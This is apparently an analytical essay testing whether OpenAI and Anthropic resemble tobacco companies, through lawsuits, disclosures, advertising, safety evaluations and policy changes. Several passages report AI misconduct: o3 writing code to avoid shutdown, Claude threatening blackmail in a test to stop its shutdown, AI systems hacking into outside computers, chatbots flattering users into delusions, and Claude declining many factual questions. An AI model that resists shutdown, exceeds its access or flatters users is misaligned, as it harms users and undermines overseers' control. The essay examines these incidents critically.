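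Eleven months later Reynolds and other American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it, the companies cast doubt on the new studies, promised money for further research and declared, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." John Hill, whose public relations firm designed the campaign, had persuaded the chief executives that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it. The research committee the companies set up that year helped prolong the controversy by supporting sceptics of the link.

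The tobacco companies behaved much the same way over addiction. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that in 1994 Philip Morris was still telling an American advisory committee that whether a substance was addictive was far more a matter of opinion than of scientific fact.

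Tobacco companies also volunteered to regulate themselves. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows the industry knew its voluntary marketing codes didn't work. The industry promoted them anyway to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

The US government eventually brought a civil racketeering case against the companies. The trial lasted about nine months, and 84 witnesses testified. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found the companies liable in a 1,683-page opinion. She wrote that they had "known many of these facts for at least 50 years or more" and had denied them to the public, the government and doctors (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *The RICO case turns 10 today*, 2016). She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents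 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*).

Kessler found too little proof that the tobacco companies had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market, the Los Angeles Times reported. But she banned words such as "light", "mild" and "natural", which had misled smokers about the risks of particular brands. That ban is an awkward precedent for anyone selling a "healthy alternative". She also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they delayed until 2017 while they appealed, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

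### One harm at a time

Her findings amount to four premises, which together make a company "like a tobacco company":

1. The product does serious harm.
2. The maker knows it.
3. The maker hides the harm or plays it down.
4. It sells the product anyway.

All four premises have to be true of the same harm, as they were of lung cancer. An argument against an AI company can easily fail this test by taking the harm from a suicide, the knowledge from a statement about human extinction and the concealment from a dispute over economic research. The fourth premise is also true of every company that hasn't shut down, so the argument depends mostly on the third, concealment.

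### Users in distress

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations went on. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, that he had broken its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. It said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

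If both numbers are right, they help OpenAI less than the company suggests, because its software could detect that the boy was in danger and still kept talking to him.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns in people who survived. One survivor, Allan Brooks, had spent about three weeks that spring convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. Months earlier, *AI 121 Part 2 The OpenAI Files*, a weekly digest of AI news, had already mentioned in passing that ChatGPT was "driving an increasing number of people crazy".

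On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had said that month that there were 800 million weekly users, which would make these groups about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

The 1.2 million are people in distress who use ChatGPT, whether or not it harmed them. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had told a chatbot about it in one week of the year, the weekly share would be about 0.03%. If each had done so in five or six weeks, it would be 0.15%, which is OpenAI's figure. So the 1.2 million could reflect distress that people would have had without ChatGPT. The number can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone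 worse.

OpenAI's test results are more informative. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, and the version before it 77%. Until that month, then, users had a model that failed about one hard case in four. (Multiplying the failure rate by 1.2 million would be a mistake, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for their difficulty.)

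OpenAI knew about at least part of this early on. In August 2024 it warned in its safety report on GPT-4o, the model many of the plaintiffs used, that people might come to rely on the model emotionally. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. That same month, according to a New York Times investigation, Altman and other executives started getting strange emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The newspaper counted nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

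In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. This is the best evidence for the second and fourth premises together, though "slightly off" is a much weaker warning than Teague's survey of cancer research.

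OpenAI itself published the safety report, the loneliness study and the account of the April mistake, all of which the cigarette makers of 1954 would have kept secret. Its record on disclosure is worse for the second half of 2025. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that people in a crisis are likely to have, but it didn't say how long it had known.

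On 14 October, Altman announced on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He gave no figures. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, wrote an article for The New York Times asking the company to prove it. OpenAI published its estimates the day before the article appeared, 13 days after Altman's post. Until then, Altman was reassuring the public about a danger whose size only his company could measure. He was playing down the danger, though not on the scale of the tobacco companies, which did so for 50 years.

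OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. A company that judges its product by how often people come back has the same incentive as a cigarette maker, even if it also introduces parental controls, as OpenAI did in September 2025.

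### Jobs

The tobacco companies were accused of suppressing research, one of the worst charges in Kessler's opinion, and OpenAI has faced a similar charge over its economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

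Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he argued that it should also build solutions, since it was putting AI into the world and not merely studying it. A spokesperson said that the economists did rigorous work and that OpenAI had widened the team's scope after hiring its first chief economist.

Kwon's answer is reasonable for a company but poor for a research department, because a firm that may publish problems only once it has solutions will publish the worst ones last. Still, the reporting describes a reluctance to publish, and nobody in it points to a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. The company's expectation of upheaval was also public. In 2023 its researchers had co-written a paper estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers.

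The first premise is also weaker here than for smoking. No one has yet shown that ChatGPT has caused mass unemployment, and economists disagree about whether to expect it. If a company played down a harm that never happened, it would still be dishonest, but it wouldn't be much like Philip Morris.

### Catastrophe

Altman and Amodei have behaved in almost the opposite way to tobacco executives on the largest danger, human extinction. No tobacco executive went to Congress to warn of a comparable danger from cigarettes and ask for a licence. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman asked the Senate the same month for an agency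 that would license powerful models.

OpenAI also publishes safety reports on its models, as its main rivals do. OpenAI itself disclosed that one of its systems had broken into another AI company during an internal test in 2026, according to a news summary on the page of CBS News' *Disney partners with TikTok to offer creator content on its app*. Clement Delangue, who runs the hacked company, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented".

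Amodei has relied on his rivals' openness. In his 2025 New York Times article against the proposed moratorium on AI regulation, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic CEO Don't Let AI Companies Off the Hook*, he cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote code to avoid being shut down. He also cited Google's statement that a version of its Gemini model was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks.

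OpenAI's public disclosures have gaps. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The most troubling allegation of concealment against Altman is that he kept information from his own directors, as with the early version of ChatGPT that Microsoft tested in India without a completed safety review. Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the New Yorker investigation, says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that credible people around OpenAI found "things were being obscured". That is serious, but it concerns who inside the company knew what, while Kessler's case was about what the public could find out.

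The tobacco industry's use of voluntary codes is a better parallel. In May 2025, two years after asking for licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company that admits the danger, writes its own rules and resists binding ones is behaving more like the tobacco industry of 1989 than that of 1954. Changing one's mind about licensing doesn't prove bad faith, though, and nobody has produced an OpenAI memo showing that its safety framework exists to keep legislators away.

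### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic meets the first premise too. Hackers that Anthropic believed were backed by China used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies, and criminals and North Korea used it in other schemes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. People have also used Claude in fraud, attempts to write malware and the theft of Mexican government data, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. CBS News' *AI's impact on warfare and weapons* reports that Anthropic more recently warned that terrorist groups had tried to develop weapons with Claude.

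These harms differ from the ones in the ChatGPT lawsuits because a spy who uses a chatbot is misusing it, while a lonely teenager who confides in one is using it more or less as intended. Smokers also get cancer from using cigarettes exactly as the maker intended, so in this respect Anthropic's product looks less like a cigarette than OpenAI's does.

But much of the difference comes from who the customers are. In late 2025, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, of which it had some 300,000 as customers. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults, and in a study it published in June 2025, only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. That share isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's, which counts users in a crisis. Still, a company that mostly sells coding help to other companies will face few lawsuits from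 grieving parents, whether or not its model is safer.

Anthropic clearly knows about the dangers of its technology. Its staff told "60 Minutes" about an experiment in which Claude controlled a fictional company's email account, learned that it was about to be shut down, and threatened to expose an employee's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after changes to the model. The company has about 60 research teams working on risks, safeguards and economic effects. Amodei himself says the company understands the danger better than most, so "knowingly" applies to Anthropic at least as much as to OpenAI.

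On concealment, Anthropic's best defence is its habit of publishing embarrassing findings, but it still has a few things to explain. On "60 Minutes" Amodei said his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs would play out within five years. By August 2026 he was saying that AI multiplies output rather than destroying jobs, according to Fortune (2026), which noted that Altman had shifted in the same direction as both companies prepared to go public. Fortune also gives the earlier forecast as half of *all* white-collar jobs, which makes Amodei's retreat look bigger than it was. Amodei denied having been too negative and said that clips on social media made him sound gloomier than his essays did.

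He may have changed his mind because of the evidence. But OpenAI's economists could offer the same excuse for their employer, and an outsider can't tell whether a forecast was revised because of evidence or convenience. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* says the Financial Times reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, hadn't had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

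Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the broader complaint that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused on catastrophes that might happen later and neglected harm from today's models, including ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, everything Anthropic publishes could be true and still leave people with a poor idea of how its product affects them now.

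If Amodei said only what Hagey's paraphrase contains, his remark also describes Anthropic. To exempt Anthropic, he has to accuse OpenAI of concealment, as he did in September, and then he needs evidence that OpenAI concealed more than Anthropic did.

### What a cigarette doesn't do

Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, according to the World Health Organization, and offer smokers little benefit beyond relieving the craving for another. ChatGPT, by contrast, is useful. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, those with an assistant built on an OpenAI model resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. OpenAI and outside economists found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations involved practical advice, information or writing.

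The larger benefits are mostly promises. Amodei talks of curing most cancers and compressing a century of medical progress into five or ten years. In August 2026 he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). But the benefits AI already provides are enough to make the comparison with tobacco fail on this point. A judge who could abolish cigarettes without any downside would probably do so, but hardly anyone would say the same of software that helps people write, learn and program.

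This objection doesn't apply to opioids, Amodei's other example on "60 Minutes". Opioids relieve severe pain, and doctors need them. The scandal was that makers misled doctors about addiction. In 2007 the company behind OxyContin pleaded guilty to marketing it as less addictive than it was. Opioids alone would have been a more accurate comparison, because a company can lie about a product that is worth having. OpenAI could also have answered that comparison more easily, by publishing the side effects of its products.

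The comparison has a different problem with future harms. Researchers could count smokers' deaths by the 1950s, but no one can count deaths from a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so "knowing" means something closer to "believing there is a serious chance". Amodei admits this about his own warnings. When "60 Minutes" asked him about the charge of "safety theater", he replied that some of what Anthropic says can be verified now, but for some of it "it will depend on the future".

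People who believe their product is dangerous are still responsible for the risk when they have no proof. Someone who sells a product while thinking it has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster is taking a risk with other people's lives that no cigarette maker ever took, even if the disaster never comes, and he needs a very good reason. In the September interview, Amodei argued that a total ban would give up the medical benefits forever and leave the technology to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Altman can say the same. A cigarette company could have made the second argument in 1954, since smokers would have bought another brand, but it could not have made the argument about medical benefits.

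### When the warning helps the sale

Tobacco companies had no reason to exaggerate how deadly cigarettes were, but an AI company might have reason to exaggerate the dangers of its models. Talk of catastrophe implies that a model is very capable, which may impress customers and investors. Critics in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating for this reason, CBS News reported. As early as March 2025, a questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* raised with him the theory that such warnings are marketing. The AI scientist Yann LeCun goes further and accuses Anthropic of using its warnings to manipulate legislators, according to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

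Others think the warnings hurt business, or at least alarm the public. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that airlines found that naming a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing, because the word worked against them. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" in October 2026, before Anthropic's share sale. Both groups could be right about different audiences, since a bank's technology chief may take a warning as a sign that Claude is powerful, while an office worker may take it to mean that she is about to lose her job.

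The British politician Darren Jones wrote in September that views in the dispute ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way.

Which warnings count as disclosure matters for the tobacco comparison. A general statement that AI might destroy humanity carries little risk for its author and makes the product sound important. It is riskier to disclose that safeguards weaken in long conversations, or that terrorists tried to use the model, because a customer, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer can act on that information. By that standard, Altman's 2015 blog post and the 2023 statement on extinction are a weaker defence for OpenAI than they seem, and the loneliness study and the distress figures are a much better one. Amodei's talk of catastrophe is similarly weak evidence of disclosure, while Anthropic's reports on misuse are stronger.

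### What is left of the charge

OpenAI is not hiding a body of settled science about its product, and no public evidence shows it doing what Reynolds did between Teague's survey and the Frank Statement, so Amodei was wrong if he meant to accuse it of that. If he meant only that his rivals sell something they know to be dangerous, he was right, but he should have included Anthropic.

The imbalance in knowledge does carry over from tobacco. Only OpenAI could count how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, because only OpenAI had the conversations. Researchers outside the tobacco companies could study smokers without the companies' permission, yet the first research based on internal documents to show what the industry had been doing did not appear until 1995. Much of the evidence about harm from chatbots is on the seller's servers, and the seller decides whether to look, what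 to measure and when to publish. OpenAI published in October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and a former employee, but nothing obliged it to do so again the following month.

The November 2025 version of the comparison fits this situation best because it described a temptation that every AI company faces. Amodei seems to understand that his own word isn't enough. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that he called for mandatory third-party testing of models in June 2026. In August he described the public's suspicion of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Independent tests before release would catch some dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They would have been less likely to catch what happened to Allan Brooks over three weeks of conversation. To catch harm like that, companies would need to report regular figures on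 what happens to people who use their products.

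## The claim to be the healthy alternative

Regular figures on what happens to chatbot users would also help to test Anthropic's opinion of itself. Hagey reports that people inside the company know its brand strategy as that of the "healthy alternative", but not what they mean by it. The phrase can carry at least three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Better products.** People who use Claude come to less harm than the same people would with ChatGPT. To show this, one would have to follow similar users of both. Comparing all customers won't do, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.
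- **Safer models.** Claude is less likely than OpenAI's models to help an attacker, deceive its user or act against instructions. This calls for the same tests on models of the same generation, preferably run by somebody neutral.
- **A safer industry.** Anthropic's conduct makes other companies more careful. This is the hardest to show, because it depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

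A company could sell a very well-behaved chatbot and spend the proceeds on speeding up a dangerous race. "Healthy" is also a stronger claim than "healthier", the word The Decoder used in its summary, because a company can be healthier than its rival and still be unhealthy.

### Four advertisements

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, place them below ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

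Anthropic responded with satirical television commercials, spending millions of dollars on its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Fortune (2026). The spots were titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and each carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Actors played the chatbots. In one spot, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, gets some sensible advice, and then hears a pitch for a site where young men can meet older women. In another, a man who wants a six-pack hears about insoles that will make him taller. The spots didn't name OpenAI, but Hagey, in the text To Vima republished, presents them as the "healthy alternative" strategy carried out in public.

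Altman said the ads were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had ruled out what they showed. He had a point, since the tagline was true but a viewer who knew nothing else would conclude that ChatGPT was about to put sales pitches in its advice. By the standard Amodei applies to Altman, that is misleading by omission. Anthropic could answer that satire exaggerates, and that a company that comes to depend on advertisers will find its rules harder to keep. The second point is a reasonable prediction, but the ads didn't present it as one.

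Altman also attacked Anthropic's prices, writing on X that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people" and that OpenAI needed to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions, the Miami Herald reported. The description was unfair, because Claude has a free version too, but his point works better as an argument for advertising. Someone has to pay for free users, and a free assistant with ads may do a poor student more good than a better one she can't afford.

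Anthropic explained its pledge in a post a few days before the game. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore the possible causes, while one funded by advertising would also have a reason to consider whether there is something to sell. The company ruled out sponsored links and paid product placement in Claude's answers. It left open the possibility of revisiting the policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it had to do so.

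A promise is better evidence of good character when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic gave up little by promising not to run advertisements, because its business customers would hardly want them in their software. OpenAI would have given up far more by making the same promise, because it has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing.

The campaign also addressed a different danger from the one in the lawsuits. The suits filed in 2025 over suicides and delusions all concern ChatGPT when it had no ads. A chatbot without ads can still flatter someone into a delusion, so Claude's lack of ads is not evidence of how often it does this.

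### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models, an unusual step for rivals, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some external safeguards, such as filters, to see how the models themselves behaved.

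Anthropic put the models into long simulated situations and looked for harmful behaviour. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). On factual questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behavior is healthier depends on the user. A doctor checking a dose would rather have no answer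 than a wrong one, but someone asking a trivia question might prefer a guess.

Anthropic had an incentive to find fault with its competitor, so its praise of o3 is strong evidence against the idea that Claude was simply the safer model. But most people who opened ChatGPT that spring were talking to GPT-4o. Anthropic's tests do support the claim that Claude was safer than GPT-4o, which is also the model that many of the plaintiffs used.

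All these models are now old. In July 2026 the testing organisation FAR.AI attacked four newer ones under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes large differences in how models behave when they act on their own as agents, and reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. On this evidence, a customer who cares about safety gains more by avoiding the weakest models than by switching from ChatGPT to Claude.

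### A C+ and a C

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 headings in six areas, and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The experts graded against an absolute standard, and each decided how to weigh the evidence within an area. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

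| Area | What the experts looked at | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | Whether published rules have clear limits and consequences | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | D+ |
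| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy | B+ | B- |
| Overall | Average of the six | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |

Anthropic came first of the nine and OpenAI second. The lead of 0.38 points is a little more than one step on the scale, such as from C to C+. Anthropic is three and a half times as far from an A as from OpenAI. The letter grades seem a somewhat arbitrary measure of the gap, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

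Governance and information sharing account for about three-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI when the letter grades are converted back to numbers. Good governance and openness are real virtues, but they are only indirect evidence that Claude is safer to use. In risk assessment, the two companies have the same letter grade, but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead for running a broader set of tests and working with a wider range of outsiders.

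The most awkward result for Anthropic is the D+ that the experts gave both companies for their plans for very powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought such AI needed more care. The experts called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that looking inside models for signs of trouble, an Anthropic speciality, would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

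The institute admits that it relies mostly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. A company with good practices that discloses little would therefore score badly, and one that discloses a lot might score too well. Some of the graders are also connected to the dispute. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, where Nathan Calvin, who criticized Amodei in October, is chief strategy officer. Another grader, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, later signed the statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", as did the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre. Their views would, if anything, have lowered Anthropic's grade, which makes its first place more credible. Anthropic's grade was only a C+, so ranking it first is consistent with calling it unsafe.

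### The promise to pause

The institute's first recommendation was that Anthropic reverse a change it had made in February. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

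On 24 February 2026, sixteen days after the Super Bowl, the company replaced that promise. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by 26 May.

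Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

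But the old promise applied only when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards for its own model. In that situation, it is no longer obvious that the world would lose a careful developer if Anthropic stopped. Suppose its model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has an 8% chance. If Anthropic stops, the chance of a disaster is 8%. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 12.6%. Going ahead makes the world safer only if Anthropic's presence cuts the rival's risk from 8% to less than about 3.2%.

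It might do that by setting an example, taking customers away from the rival or building AI that helps with defence. Amodei believes in all three, but the case for dropping the promise depends entirely on their being powerful.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He argues that this damages the industry, asking why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

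### Does the example spread?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how his "race to the top" is supposed to work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes "a real tension", since a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

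Safety frameworks are Amodei's best example of rivals following Anthropic's lead. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. Some of the credit belongs to the British government, which had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. GovAI writes that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

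On the promise to pause, however, OpenAI seems to have influenced Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally ten months later. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have also weakened their pledges, and its reviewers say the retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, Stuart Russell, complains on the institute's site that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

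In September 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If OpenAI and Google give evaluators the same access, that would be good evidence for the third claim, though the White House would again deserve part of the credit.

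### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

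Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the list includes both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. It includes Nate Soares, who runs an institute devoted to the danger of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Soares and Verdon are very unlikely to mean the same thing by "safe". Verdon more likely objects to Anthropic's power and its support for regulation.

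Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor that got an F in the Index, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. The mathematicians and novelists on the list have no such ties, but they also lack inside knowledge of Anthropic. So the number of signatures shows how widely people distrust the company's image but adds little to what was already known about its conduct.

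The charges must be judged on their merits, and the most serious concerns self-improving AI. Constantin reports that, in its announcement, the center accused Anthropic of warning about such AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but object that only Anthropic presents itself as the safety company. Their complaint therefore does little to defend OpenAI.

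Amodei had answered most of this a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. His best example was Mythos, a model that was remarkably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it let only a small group of partners use them for defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

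On lobbying, he said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. This is a direct answer on that law, but it doesn't settle the question of the draft federal bill on Calvin's list.

Holding back Mythos was expensive and probably prevented some crimes. But the signatories are mainly worried about what Anthropic builds, and a model it doesn't sell may still help it build the next one. One of Calvin's items was that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Another, which Mowshowitz also lists, was a compliance framework with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

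After incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' computers, Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic may have been right about the cause, but by blaming the settings it sounded much like the companies to which it wants to be a healthy alternative.

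### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). This was closer to what his critics had asked for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

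Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That wait is short, but it begins to address the complaint about internal use.

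These steps are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe. Nine months later, it delayed alone. Six weeks may be too short a delay to reduce its influence, but in that case it could have kept a promise to pause for six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The old policy was written for roughly that situation and would have required a pause, but Anthropic now decides case by case.

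OpenAI's two-week stop that summer came in a year of security trouble. Anthropic's delay was three times as long, and Anthropic says nothing had gone wrong. This is one of the clearer differences in conduct between the two companies. The timing also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because the company made the announcement eleven days after its share sale, too late to help sell the shares.

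*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of waiting. The figure is so low because Anthropic continues smaller experiments in the meantime and its competitors don't stop at all.

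Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A six-week delay to fix known weaknesses is sensible engineering if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, it is far too short, and praise for it could make people think the problem is under control.

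### Low-tar cigarettes

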